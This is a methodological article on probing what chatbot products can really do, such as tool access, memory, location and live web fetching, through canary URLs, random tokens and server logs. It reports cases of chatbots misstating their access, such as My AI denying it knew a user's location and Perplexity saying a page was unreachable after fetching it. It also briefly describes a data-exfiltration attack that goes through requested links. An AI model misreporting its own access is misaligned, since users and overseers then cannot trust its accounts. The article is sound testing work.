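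To test for tool access, the tester needs tasks long enough that a model without the tool never completes them, which is well beyond the length at which it becomes unreliable. For example, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes an especially hard program that was run on 30 different inputs. The best model solved only 6 of the 120 tasks based on this program, but all six were among the 60 that asked for its final output, a success rate of 10% on those tasks. A tester who used one of those 60 tasks would wrongly conclude about one time in ten that the model had the tool.

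The best control is the same model accessed through the API, with no tools supplied and reasoning at its highest setting. Some companies don't offer this. Muse Spark's API, for example, was open only to selected partners at launch, so an outsider would have had to use the strongest comparable model and leave a wide margin. An open-weight model run on the tester's own computer is weaker but certain to have no hidden tools.

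The number of trials also matters, because a control that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). After 100 failures out of 100, that limit falls to 3%. Using several independent challenges helps, since a model without tools that had a 14% chance of passing each one would pass three in a row only about 0.3% of the time. The tester should also give the challenge to a product known to run code. If that product fails too, the task is probably badly worded.

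### Reading back a file

To test whether a product keeps files between turns, the tester has the chatbot write a file in one turn and read it in a later one. The file's contents must stay out of the conversation, or the model could copy them from there.

A tester can ask the model to run a script that generates 32 random bytes, saves them to a file and prints only their hash. In a later turn, the tester asks for the bytes, hashes them on their own computer and compares the result with the first hash. If the hashes match, the product kept the bytes, because running the script again would have produced different ones. Where the product displays its code, the tester should check that the script did not print the bytes the first time. In the strictest version, the script hashes the bytes many times in a row and prints only the final result, so that the model cannot invent bytes and work out a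 matching hash by reasoning.

Reading the file from a new conversation tests how far the storage extends. In 2024 Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* described such a test of custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users configure for particular purposes. One GPT could read and overwrite a file created in another, because all of a user's GPTs shared one container. The post also suggests asking each GPT for its hostname, the name of the machine it runs on. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024.

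If the file is gone, the product may still have storage and may have deleted the file after a period of inactivity. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with delays of a minute, an hour and a day.

### Planting a random word

In a memory test, the tester tells the chatbot a random word in one conversation and asks for it in another. Unlike a hash test, this test stays valid as models improve, because reasoning cannot recover a word that never reached the model. If the tester uses two words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, the usual length of passphrase word lists, the chatbot has about a 1 in 60 million chance of guessing both.

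As a control, the tester asks the same question from a second account that has never seen the words. If the model answers correctly there, the question itself probably revealed the words. The tester can also ask the question from the first account with its memory setting switched off.

The wording of the planted message matters because products do not remember everything. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found that ChatGPT saves only some information, in compressed form. Most entries were ordinary preferences or details about work, so ChatGPT is more likely to keep "My boat is called Cobalt Trumpet" than "Remember this code". The tester should also type the words rather than ask the chatbot to invent them. An analysis quoted in Willison's *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”* found that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations contained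 the user's messages but not its own replies.

Many users instead ask the chatbot to list everything it remembers. Anthropic uses this method too. Its feature for importing memories from another chatbot is a prompt that asks that chatbot to write them out. But *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, warns that when ChatGPT writes out its memory, it sometimes invents saved memories from other material in its input. A random word in such a list is good evidence of memory, but its position there doesn't reliably show where the product stores it.

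Memory can also spoil other tests. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background, which ChatGPT attributed to his having mentioned being there before. He also had to restart a test of whether o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, because he realised that it could tell where he lived from his earlier chats. Testers should use a new account or switch memory off for everything except the memory test.

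### Finding out whether it knows where you are

In April 2023, a user posted screenshots in which Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, denied knowing his location and then told him where to find the nearest McDonald's. Fortune (2023) got similar results in its own conversations. Snapchat's maker, Snap (2023), explained that My AI could use a person's location to recommend places if that person was sharing it with Snapchat.

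The denial was misleading, but it may have accurately described the model's input. If the serving software looked up nearby restaurants and gave the model only their names and addresses, the model would never have received the user's coordinates. Snap's explanation does not establish whether this happened. Either way, the product had access to the location, and a practical question revealed that access after direct questioning had failed to.

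A stricter test needs a location that the chatbot could not guess. The tester can list 20 towns, pick one at random and set a test phone to report that it is there. Software developers do this routinely. The tester then asks for the nearest pharmacy without naming the town. A product without location data has about a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right town, even if it knows the list, and about a 1 in 400 chance of being right in two rounds.

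The product might also estimate the location from the phone's network address. To check, the tester can use a VPN, a service that makes the connection appear to come from elsewhere, and choose a server in a different town from the one the phone reports. The product is reading the device's location if its recommendations are for the town the phone reports, and using the network address if they are for the VPN server's town. The tester should then withdraw the location permission and wait before repeating the test, because Snap warned that My AI might take a little while to register the change.

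### Tools and inserted information

A product can pass a test of memory or location even if the model has no tool for either, because the serving software may insert the information into the model's input before the conversation starts. For example, a chatbot that gives the right date has probably read it in that input, so the answer does not show that it can consult a clock.

The inserted text can be long. When Willison had ChatGPT write out the information it had about him in May 2025, the result included his country, the local hour, his phone model, his subscription, the age of his account and long summaries of earlier conversations. ChatGPT could therefore have passed a simple memory test without calling any tool. When Willison examined Claude in September 2025, it started each conversation with no record of earlier ones and had two tools, `conversation_search` and `recent_chats`, for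 looking them up. But Anthropic had just announced a memory summary for business customers, so even then, whether Claude needed a tool to recall earlier conversations depended on the subscription.

A tester can distinguish a working tool from inserted text by asking for more than the text is likely to hold. ChatGPT's inserted information gave the hour but not the minute, so a chatbot that repeatedly gives the correct time to the second must be getting it from somewhere else. To test memory, the tester can plant a different pair of words in each of 50 conversations and later ask for a few of them at random. A short summary would probably omit most of the pairs, while a search tool could find any of them.

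This method may not distinguish a tool call from an automatic search, in which the serving software searches after each message and inserts whatever it finds, without any call from the model. Willison at first assumed that ChatGPT's memory worked by automatic search. The two may look the same in the chat window unless the product displays its tool calls, as Claude did for memory. Someone who only wants to know what data a product can reach may not need to tell them apart. The difference matters more to a user who wants to control when the product uses that data, because automatically inserted text can affect any answer, including a generated image.

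## Canary URLs and server logs

To test web access, the tester can put a canary token on a page at a canary URL and compare the chatbot's answer with the server log. Security researchers call a request to a canary URL a callback.

### Running the test

1. Use a website whose server log you can read, and set the log to record the full headers of every request.
2. Generate 32 random hexadecimal digits and use them as the page's path, the part of the address after the site's name. Don't put them in the site's name, because the companies that issue security certificates publish those names in lists that bots watch.
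3. Put some ordinary text and a random token in the page's HTML. The token must have no connection with the address, or the model could work it out without opening the page.
4. Don't link to the page or open it in a browser. Watch the log for an hour, and discard the address if anything requests it.
5. Start a new conversation, note the time, paste in the full address, and ask for a summary and the token.
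6. Save the whole answer, including any warnings, and keep checking the log for a day.
7. Repeat with a new address and a new token each time, and make some control visits without the chatbot.

There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible paths of this length. A bot that tried a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to get through them, so any visitor to the page must have received the address from somewhere.

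Researchers should also check the site's robots.txt file, because some chatbots won't open a page that it disallows. Anyone can read the file, so it should not contain the canary URL.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* used much the same design to test 12 assistants. The testers gave each assistant two secret addresses and asked it to summarise the page and report a reference number, which was the token.

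ChatGPT may not open a canary URL automatically, because nobody has published the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that an independent web index has already recorded. For any other address, it either tries a different website or shows the user a warning first. This protects against attackers, who can sometimes trick a model into requesting an address that contains the user's private data and then read the data in a server log. The tester should paste the address into the chat personally, write down any warning and accept it. The test can still work, since ChatGPT opened secret addresses that Search Engine World's testers had pasted in, but the safeguard could explain a missing request.

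Willison met a similar restriction in January 2026 when he tested `container.download`, an undocumented ChatGPT tool. According to ChatGPT, the tool saved files from the web in its code environment. He had it download a file from a server that logged requests, and a request arrived from a Microsoft data centre with the user agent ChatGPT-User. But when he had ChatGPT assemble a new address and download from that, the tool returned an error because ChatGPT had not viewed the address earlier in the conversation. If he had tried only assembled addresses, he might have concluded that the tool did not work.

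ChatGPT's page reader also uses the name ChatGPT-User, so the user agent could not show which tool made the request. A tester can find out by placing a large file of random bytes at the canary URL and asking for its SHA-256 hash. A correct hash shows that the file reached an environment that runs code. The file should be large because a model could copy the contents of a short one into the code it writes.

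A callback can also show whether code run by a chatbot can access the internet directly. The tester asks the chatbot to run a short program that requests the canary URL and gives two random words as its user agent. If those words appear in the log, the program very probably made the request, since a page reader would normally give its own name.

### Reading a log entry

IPinfo, a company that sells data about network addresses, published the log entry from a visit by ChatGPT in April 2026. Most web servers record the same fields by default.

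| Field | Value in the entry | Can the visitor fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 20.227.140.35 | Not easily, but it may belong to an intermediary |
| Time | 7 April 2026, 11:15:41 UTC | No, the website's server sets it |
| Page requested | `/` (the home page) | The visitor chooses it, but has to know a canary URL to request one |
| Status and size | 200 (success), 6,759 bytes | No, they describe the server's reply |
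| Referrer (the page the visitor came from) | none | Yes |
| User agent | ChatGPT-User/1.0 | Yes |

A visitor who wants to read a page gains little from using a false network address, because the server sends the page to that address. But the visitor can use a proxy, a machine that makes the request on its behalf, and the log then shows the proxy's address. The website may also use a proxy, such as Cloudflare's network. The site's server then receives every request from Cloudflare, with the visitor's address in an extra header. Visitors can forge this header, so the tester should trust only the value that the site's own proxy adds.

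Full logs contain other headers, such as those listing the file formats and languages the visitor accepts. Visitors can fake all of these, but the headers can still be useful when they conflict, as when one identifies a Mac browser and another gives Linux as the operating system.

User agents don't reliably identify who sent a request. Evil Martians' *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026) found about 650 requests in the consultancy's logs that carried the names of AI products but came from vulnerability scanners. These requests went directly to files such as `/.env` and `/id_rsa`, where careless site owners leave passwords and keys. Some AI products also send the user agent of an ordinary browser.

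To check a name, the tester can compare the network address with the ranges that the company publishes. Google publishes these ranges for the programs that fetch pages at a user's request, along with the pattern their host names follow. The tester can look up the host name for an address (a reverse DNS lookup), then look up the address for that name and confirm that it matches the original address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can give it any host name, including one that looks like Google's. Not every company makes this possible. When Search Engine World ran its test, Anthropic published no address list, and Claude's requests came from machines in Google's cloud.

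These checks matter less for a canary URL than for ordinary traffic. If a request for a secret address arrives five seconds after the tester pastes it into a chatbot, the chatbot is the likely cause, even if the log lists the visitor as Firefox.

### The four possible results

The tester now has a log and an answer, and can compare them.

| Request in the log | Token in the answer | What this supports | What else to check |
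|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The product fetched the page live and the model received its text | Whether the token was already in the conversation or the chatbot's memory |
| Yes | No | Something opened the address, probably the product | Previews, scanners, a failed download, or a model that ignored the page |
| No | Yes | The model received the text from a stored copy or by another route | Caches, an earlier test with the same address, gaps in the log |
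| No | No | Very little | Whether the tool was missing, unused, blocked or restricted |

A request in the server log and the correct token in the model's reply are together strong evidence of a live fetch. The model has a one in a million chance of guessing a six-digit token, and a smaller chance of guessing a longer one. However, the model may not have asked for the page itself, because the serving software may automatically open every link in a user's message.

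When the log shows a request but the answer lacks the token, the chatbot may say that it could not open the page, which can be false. Search Engine World reports that Perplexity's fetcher downloaded a page, but Perplexity's answer said that the page could not be accessed. In Search Engine World's companion test, *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?*, Perplexity made the same claim but also reported a number from the page. Testers should therefore search the answer for the token and disregard what the chatbot says about its access.

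The companion test also shows that a product can fetch something its answer doesn't use. Each page had a false reference number in its HTML. A script on the page requested the real number from a second address and replaced the false number with it, so only a program that ran the script could find the real one. Grok sent requests from several machines, and one of them ran the script and collected the real number, but Grok's answer contained the false one. Perhaps the model received a copy of the page from another machine. A tester who had read only the log would have concluded that the model had received the real number.

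If a chatbot repeats the token but the server log shows no request, a cache usually supplied the page. Swetrix, a web analytics company, warns that a delivery network such as Cloudflare's can answer a visitor from a stored copy without leaving a trace in the site's server log. This can't happen on the first visit to a new address, because no copy exists yet. It can easily happen on the second, so a tester who gives one canary URL to three chatbots in turn may record only the first. Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a new address for every trial and also reading the delivery network's log.

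If there is no request in the server log and no token in the model's answer, the product may have no web tool, or it may have one that it didn't use or that its rules blocked from opening this page. A refusal with a specific reason, such as ChatGPT's link warning, is more informative than no explanation.

### Willison and the two crawlers

A log can show accurately who visited a page, but the tester can still misjudge why. In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, Willison (2025) described his own mistake of this kind in detail.

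He was testing ChatGPT agent, a new feature that operated a web browser for the user. On 4 August 2025 he created a page on his website that recorded the headers of every request, and asked the agent to visit it and report what it found. The page had a heading, a line of text and a second line added by a script. After 15 seconds the agent described all three, so it had opened the page in a browser that ran the script.

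The log contained a matching request. Its user agent was Chrome on a Mac, but another header listed the operating system as Linux, and Willison at first thought ChatGPT was hiding its identity. He then found a header naming chatgpt.com and a cryptographic signature that lets a website confirm where a request came from, so this part of his experiment was sound.

A second request arrived 76 seconds after the first. It was labelled as coming from Bingbot, the crawler that collects pages for Microsoft's search engine, and Microsoft's checking tool confirmed that the IP address was Bingbot's. Willison had not opened the page in his own browser, and ChatGPT seemed to be the only possible source of the URL.

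He tried again with a second new address. This time the extra visit came from the crawler of Yandex, a Russian search engine, and a reverse DNS lookup confirmed that it was real too. On a third attempt, both crawlers visited the page. Willison concluded that ChatGPT agent was leaking the addresses it visited, and said so on social media.

He had no good explanation. He guessed that the agent ran on Microsoft's cloud behind a proxy, but noted that an encrypted connection should prevent a proxy from reading the full address. A reader, Jatan Loya, then asked whether he had switched on Crawler Hints in Cloudflare, the service his site's traffic passed through. He had switched it on at some point and forgotten about it.

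According to Cloudflare's *Crawler Hints*, the setting treats a request for a page that Cloudflare has no stored copy of as a sign that the page is new or has changed. Cloudflare then reports the address to IndexNow, a system for telling search engines about fresh content. Microsoft Bing's *Cloudflare Supports IndexNow via one-click Integration* names Microsoft and Yandex as partners, which explains the two crawlers that came. According to Cloudflare's *From 0 to 20 billion*, Cloudflare processed every such request on participating sites, rather than the sample it uses for other products.

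The test itself had triggered Cloudflare's Crawler Hints setting each time. Cloudflare never has a stored copy of a new address, so it always treats the first visit to one as a sign of fresh content, whoever makes it. Willison doesn't describe repeating the test with the setting off, but Crawler Hints explains the timing and the choice of search engines, neither of which his theory about ChatGPT explained. He deleted or corrected his social media posts and rewrote the article.

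Repeating the test made the false conclusion look stronger. Three trials were enough to show that the crawlers' visits were no coincidence, but Cloudflare's setting was on in all three, so they could not separate its effect from ChatGPT's. His trials estimated the top line of this ratio and gave no information about the bottom one:

P(crawlers come | ChatGPT visits a new page) / P(crawlers come | any other program visits a new page)

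If ChatGPT had been leaking addresses, the ratio would have been high. With Crawler Hints on, it was probably close to 1.

To estimate the bottom line, the tester makes a control visit by requesting another new address from a computer with no connection to the chatbot. They use a simple download program without add-ons, such as curl, because a browser extension may report addresses to its maker. The table shows what Willison could have expected from this and three other trials under each explanation.

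| Trial with a new address | If ChatGPT leaked it | If Cloudflare reported it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT visits | Crawlers come | Crawlers come |
| Nobody visits | No crawlers | No crawlers |
| A download program visits | No crawlers | Crawlers come |
| ChatGPT visits with Crawler Hints off | Crawlers come | No crawlers |

Willison ran the first trial three times. The second would have misled him further, though it looks like a sensible control. The server logs would have shown no requests for an unvisited page, so ChatGPT would have seemed even more likely to be responsible. Only the last two trials distinguish between the explanations.

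One control visit may not be enough, since crawlers don't always come. Suppose the tester visits ten new addresses in random order, five with ChatGPT and five with the download program. If crawlers follow all five ChatGPT visits and none of the others, the tester can be fairly confident that ChatGPT makes a difference. There are 252 ways to choose five visits out of ten, so that split would have only a 1 in 252 chance of occurring by chance alone.

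### Link previews and security scanners

A canary URL can also get visits before the tester gives it to a chatbot, usually because the tester sent the address to a colleague or another device.

Many messaging apps open a link to make a small preview of the page. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) tested how they do it, and although the details are now old, the differences between apps are still useful to know. In WhatsApp, iMessage and Viber, the sender's phone opened the link. Slack, Discord, LinkedIn and several others opened it from the company's servers. Two apps opened it from the recipient's phone as soon as the message appeared on the screen. A tester who sends a canary URL through Slack should therefore expect the log to show a request from Slack's servers, and one who uses WhatsApp may see a request from their own phone.

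Requests for link previews can look like requests from an AI agent. When Mysk sent a link to a 2.6 GB file through Instagram, several Facebook servers began downloading it at once and fetched about 24.7 GB in total. Instagram's and LinkedIn's preview servers also ran scripts on the pages they opened, so a visitor that runs a script is not necessarily a chatbot's browser. Even a request from a confirmed Google address could be for a preview, because Google's list of fetchers includes one that makes previews for its Messages app.

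Chat products might also generate previews of pasted links. The log would then show that the product opened the page, but not that the model received any of its content. This is another reason to put a token on the page.

Security scanners are the other common cause. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes services such as URLScan and VirusTotal that open web pages to look for malicious content. Many companies use them to automatically check links in employees' incoming email, so a scanner may visit a canary URL that the tester emails to a colleague. Some scanners also publish the addresses they check, which means the canary URL is no longer secret.

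The best precaution is to create the address on the computer used to access the chatbot and paste it straight into the chat. If that is impossible, the tester can send two addresses by the same route and give only one to the chatbot. Any visit to the other must have come from something along that route.

### The 2026 comparisons of major chatbots

*I prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Gemini and watched my Nginx logs*, by the Hacker News user startages (2026), is an early comparison of several chatbots. In April, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity fetched pages live under their own names. Microsoft Copilot's requests looked like those of an ordinary Chrome browser on Linux. startages found no requests with a Google user agent for Gemini, even after several prompts that should have made it consult the web, and inferred that it had answered from Google's stored copies.

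The result for Gemini was weaker than it looked, because a search for Google's user agents would miss a request made under another name. Readers also could not check the sources of the other requests, because the network addresses in the post came from ranges reserved for examples, as one reader noticed.

Search Engine World's test of 12 assistants has since superseded the April result. In it, Gemini fetched the secret pages live, under just the name "Google". The article doesn't give the test's date, but *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, from the same series, dates its own test to 10 and 11 June 2026. The last column shows whether each assistant stayed away from a second page that robots.txt disallowed.

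| Assistant | User agent | Source of the requests | Obeyed robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's published addresses | Yes |
| Claude | Claude-User | Google's cloud | Yes |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Perplexity's published addresses | Yes |
| Mistral | MistralAI-User | Mistral | No |
| Gemini | Google | A Google proxy | No |
| Meta AI | meta-webindexer | Meta | No |
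| Copilot | Chrome on Linux | Diffbot, a web-scraping company | No |
| DeepSeek | Firefox on Linux | Huawei's cloud | No |
| Qwen | Chrome | Proxies in Norway and Turkey | No |
| ERNIE | Baidu's crawler and several false names | Baidu and other Chinese hosts | No |
| Grok | Mac browsers | 17 addresses in several countries | No |
| Kimi | Various browsers | 10 addresses around the world | No |

Only four of the 12 used a user-agent name that clearly identified the assistant. A website owner who counted AI visits by user agent would have missed most of the rest, and someone looking for Microsoft's IP addresses would not have found Copilot. The canary URLs revealed these visits because each assistant was given a different one.

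The test covered one site and one round of prompts, and its protocol lists no control visits. The lack of controls hardly affects whether we can conclude that the assistants read pages, since the article reports that every page fetched came back with its exact token. It does make details such as Grok's 17 IP addresses less certain. A correct token proves that at least one of those requests supplied the page to Grok, but some of the others might have come from a different service that had learned the URL. Grok is the more likely source, given a separate test reported by PPC Land. In December 2025, the security company DataDome asked Grok to fetch a single page and recorded 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, and none of the requests named Grok or xAI.

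The two Gemini results are compatible if Gemini reads different pages in different ways. Google has copies of most public pages, and Gemini can answer from those. It has no copy of a secret page, so Gemini can read one only by fetching it live. Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot* uses the same distinction to explain why Gemini appears to run scripts on some pages but not on others. Google's crawler runs scripts when it adds a page to the search index, whereas Gemini's live fetch in the companion test read only the raw HTML. A tester who wants to know whether a product can fetch pages live should use a new, unpublished page, even though many everyday questions may never trigger a live fetch.

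In the discussion of startages's post, a commenter from IPinfo had asked Perplexity to review a website and then found visits from genuine Googlebot addresses in the log. Perplexity may have caused the visits, or a service connected to the site may have sent its address to Google. Controls are still needed because researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the log without a control visit.

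Results like these also go out of date quickly. In September and October 2026, Evil Martians recorded requests from Google's AI fetchers and Grok's fetch tools under identifiable names, though a count based on user agents misses any disguised requests. ChatGPT-User made 16,445 requests to the company's site in those two months, 92% fewer than between May and July. Evil Martians had changed nothing on its side, and it couldn't tell from its logs whether ChatGPT was fetching fewer pages live or its users were asking about the company less.

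## Tracing where a chatbot's web content comes from

In Search Engine World's test, every visitor to a canary URL received the same page, so there was no way to tell from the log which of Grok's 17 IP addresses had supplied the content of its answer. A similar problem arises when a chatbot repeats a token without visiting the page. It is using a copy that an earlier visitor made, and a public page may have had hundreds of visitors.

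Testers can solve both problems by giving every visitor a different token. Suppose a website about an invented painter lists her home town as Port Ellis when Google's crawler visits, and as North Harlan when Microsoft's does. If a chatbot later says she comes from Port Ellis, that detail very probably came from the copy Google's crawler collected, even if neither company made the chatbot.

### A different page for every visitor

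Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tried to trace where 22 chatbots get their web content. They bought 20 .com domains and wrote a website for each about a fictitious person or company. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a parent's name. When a visitor arrived, the server filled the blanks with values generated for that visitor and recorded them.

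The server identified each visitor by its user agent and its autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network an IP address belongs to. A visitor that returned with the same pair got the same values. This method counts two programs as one visitor if they share a user agent and a network, and counts a single crawler as several visitors if it keeps changing its user agent.

The researchers submitted the sites to the search engines Google, Bing and Brave, linked to them from four other websites, and waited two months. In March and April 2026 they asked each chatbot about each person or company by name, without giving the site's address. The first prompt told the chatbot to search the internet and asked for the details in the blanks. The second asked whether it had found any "variant websites" with different information, in case other copies had reached it by another route. They turned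 off chat history wherever they could.

DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid returned nothing from the sites and often replied that they could find no such person or company. The other 18 chatbots returned tokens.

Seiden and colleagues counted a visitor as a chatbot's source only if the chatbot had returned at least two of that visitor's tokens. They excluded any token that had gone to two visitors and any that was part of a longer one, such as "Port" in "West Port". They also excluded all numbers, because a chatbot might write "2024" for an unrelated reason.

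Anyone who copies this method should keep the site off content delivery networks that cache pages. Such a network could serve one visitor's copy of a page to another, and the tokens would then identify the wrong visitor.

### Whose copies the chatbots returned

| Who had received the tokens | Chatbots that returned them |
|---|---|
| The chatbot company's own declared crawler | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
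| Google's search crawler, for another company's chatbot | Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 |
| Brave's search crawler, for another company's chatbot | Claude, Venice, Vibe |
| Visitors that looked like ordinary browsers | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

Some chatbots appear twice because they returned tokens from more than one kind of visitor. According to the paper's text, 10 of the 18 chatbots returned content collected by Google's, Microsoft's or Brave's search crawler, but its tables list 11. Of those 11, Gemini and Copilot used their own company's crawler, and the other nine relied on another company's.

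Anyone can call a program Googlebot, so the researchers checked which networks the visitors came from. All the Googlebot tokens had gone to Google's own network. Brave doesn't publish which networks its crawler uses, but its search results displayed tokens that had gone to the same network as the Bravebot visitor. These chatbots were therefore using material that the search engines had collected, rather than sending their own crawlers under a false name.

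A token identifies the visitor that received the page, but it doesn't show how the copy reached the chatbot. Google's copy might reach Grok through a licence or through a company that collects Google's results and sells them. The browser-like visitors are even harder to trace, since they could belong to the chatbot's maker or to a contractor. Kimi returned tokens from Googlebot and from visitors with eight different browser-like names. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

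Search Engine World saw Claude and ChatGPT open canary URLs live. In the study by Seiden and colleagues, however, Claude returned only tokens from Brave's crawler, and ChatGPT returned only tokens from OAI-SearchBot, one of OpenAI's declared bots. The results probably differ because Search Engine World pasted in an address, which a product may fetch live, while Seiden and colleagues asked about a name, which it may look up in a search index.

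### Taking the sites offline

To find out which chatbots could work from stored copies, the researchers took ten of the sites offline. They gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed every bot. They repeated their questions after one week and again after two, then restored all the sites and asked twice more.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content under both conditions. (The paper's detailed tables would add a thirteenth, Solar, which its summary table leaves out.) An offline site can't answer a live request, so any content a chatbot returns from it during that time must come from a stored copy. Grok and ERNIE also returned text that had been served to browser-like visitors, so not all the copies came from search engines.

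The robots.txt result is harder to interpret. Those sites were still running, so a chatbot could have used an old copy, or ignored the file and fetched the page again. The tokens can't distinguish these cases, because a returning visitor received the same values as before. Seiden and colleagues say they have not shown any particular crawler breaking the rules.

Duck.ai, Granite, Llama and Nova returned nothing from the offline sites. Duck.ai also returned nothing from the sites with a robots.txt file, but the other three still returned content from them. After the offline sites came back, Duck.ai and Granite returned their content at the one-week check, but Llama and Nova did so only at the two-week check. A live fetch should work as soon as a site is back, so the delay suggests that Llama and Nova use an index that drops offline pages and takes time to add them back. But each check was a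 single round of questions, so Llama and Nova could simply have missed the pages at the one-week check.

If the server also changed each visitor's tokens every day, a token in a chatbot's answer would show which visitor copied the page and on what day. Testers could then measure how old the chatbot's stored pages are and tell whether it had fetched a page after robots.txt disallowed it.

### Could the matches be luck?

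A chatbot that knows nothing about an invented painter may make up a home town for her that might happen to match a token. Seiden and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to matter, because each token came from a pool of at least 1,000 values. They put the chance of a coincidental match at about one in 1,000 for one token and one in a million for two.

Those figures apply to a visitor chosen in advance, but the researchers compared each answer with the tokens of every visitor to the site, an average of 592 visitors. With N visitors and a pool of V values, the chance that one guess matches somebody's token is N/V. The chance that two guesses both match the same visitor is N/V². The smallest pool they used had 4,761 values, which gives the following results.

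| Event | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One guess matches a particular visitor's token | 1/4,761 | 0.02% |
| One guess matches any visitor's token | 592/4,761 | 12% |
| Two guesses match the same visitor's tokens | 592/4,761² | 0.003% |
| Two or more of ten guesses match the same visitor's tokens | about 45 × 592/4,761² | 0.12% |

A single matching token therefore provides almost no evidence here, and the researchers were right to require two. The figure in the last row is higher than the one above it because a site had ten blanks, which form 45 possible pairs.

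These calculations assume that the chatbot guesses independently and at random from the researchers' pool, that every value is equally likely, and that no two visitors share a value. Most of these assumptions overstate the risk of a chance match. A real chatbot doesn't know the pool and often reports finding nothing, and the other pools were larger. But name generators and language models may both produce common names more often, which would make matches more likely. Discarding values that had gone to two visitors helps with this, since common names are the most likely to repeat.

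The two-token rule is also looser than it first appears, because it adds up tokens from all 20 sites. One match on the painter's site and another on an unrelated company's site would count as two. The study recorded 4,042 different visitors, who each came to about three sites on average. Under the assumptions above, a chatbot that invented an answer for all 200 blanks would falsely match an average of 0.07 to 0.36 visitors, depending on how unevenly the visits were spread. That is far more than one in a million, though no real chatbot is likely to guess so often.

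The findings about search crawlers are still reliable. Even if Googlebot opened all 20 sites, the chance that 200 random guesses would include two of its tokens is below 0.1%, and Googlebot was matched to seven chatbots. Matches to browser-like visitors need more caution, especially those that only just met the two-token rule, because a false match could involve any of thousands of obscure visitors.

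Two changes would strengthen the argument. To measure the false-positive rate directly, the researchers could generate tokens for a few hundred imaginary visitors, never serve them to anyone, and count how often the tokens appear in the chatbots' answers. They could also draw tokens from larger pools. If each token were a pair of random words, as in the memory test, a random guess would match one of 592 visitors only about once in 100,000 tries, so one token would be enough.

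### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Companies have used a simpler version of this method in disputes. They set up a trap page that should be closed to everyone, or to everyone except one visitor, and check whether a chatbot repeats its content. A trap page needs only one token, but the conclusion depends on the page having been closed to everyone else.

Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, published the result of such a test on 4 August 2025 in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. It set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described what was on them. Cloudflare accused the company of repeatedly changing its user agent, IP addresses and ASNs to hide its crawling.

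In its reply, reported in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity argued that its "user-driven agents" differ from crawlers because they fetch pages only when a user asks for something. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents, for Perplexity's own, and that it used BrowserBase only "occasionally".

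The two arguments respond to different accusations. Perplexity's answers are good evidence that it could get the content of pages whose owner had disallowed all bots. The argument about user-driven agents is that robots.txt should not apply to their visits, which is consistent with that evidence. The BrowserBase argument is about the millions of requests to other websites, and answers about a few test domains can't show who sent those requests.

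Cloudflare could have settled part of the dispute by serving a different token to each visitor, including Perplexity's declared crawler and every browser-like visitor. The tokens in Perplexity's answers would then have shown which visitor was supplying it with the test pages. Claims about traffic to other sites would still have needed separate evidence.

Seiden and colleagues found no browser-like source for Perplexity in 2026. Perplexity returned tokens only from its declared crawler and from Googlebot, even on the sites whose robots.txt disallowed all bots. After two weeks of blocking, it returned none from those sites. This does not refute Cloudflare, because the researchers asked about names instead of domains, their sites had been open to crawlers for two months beforehand, and Perplexity may have changed its methods since August 2025.

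### Reddit's test post

Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI but tries to stop other AI companies from collecting them. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, along with SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it accuses of scraping Google's search results. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit created a "test post" that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or its co-defendants must have scraped them from Google's results pages.

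If only Google's crawler could reach the post, the text must have passed through Google on its way to Perplexity. But Reddit describes the test in a single paragraph and does not give the post's text or the number of queries, or explain how it kept other visitors out. Reddit also does not mention a control, such as a second post hidden even from Google, which should never have appeared in an answer.

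The next step, from Google to Perplexity, needs other evidence. Reddit points out that SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer. Figures that Reddit subpoenaed from Google show that the three scraping companies collected about 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit material over 13 days in July 2025, and that SerpApi collected about 1.8 billion of them. These figures are evidence of large-scale scraping, but they don't show which customers received the pages. Reddit says that Perplexity "and/or" its co-defendants did the scraping, which leaves the exact route open.

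In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) called the test "a single instance" and described Reddit's conclusion as speculation. It mainly argued that even if SerpApi had scraped the post from Google and passed it on, Perplexity would only have used material that someone else had obtained, and that the law Reddit relied on forbids bypassing a protection, not using the results. When it disputed the test, Perplexity offered no other explanation of how the post had reached its answers.

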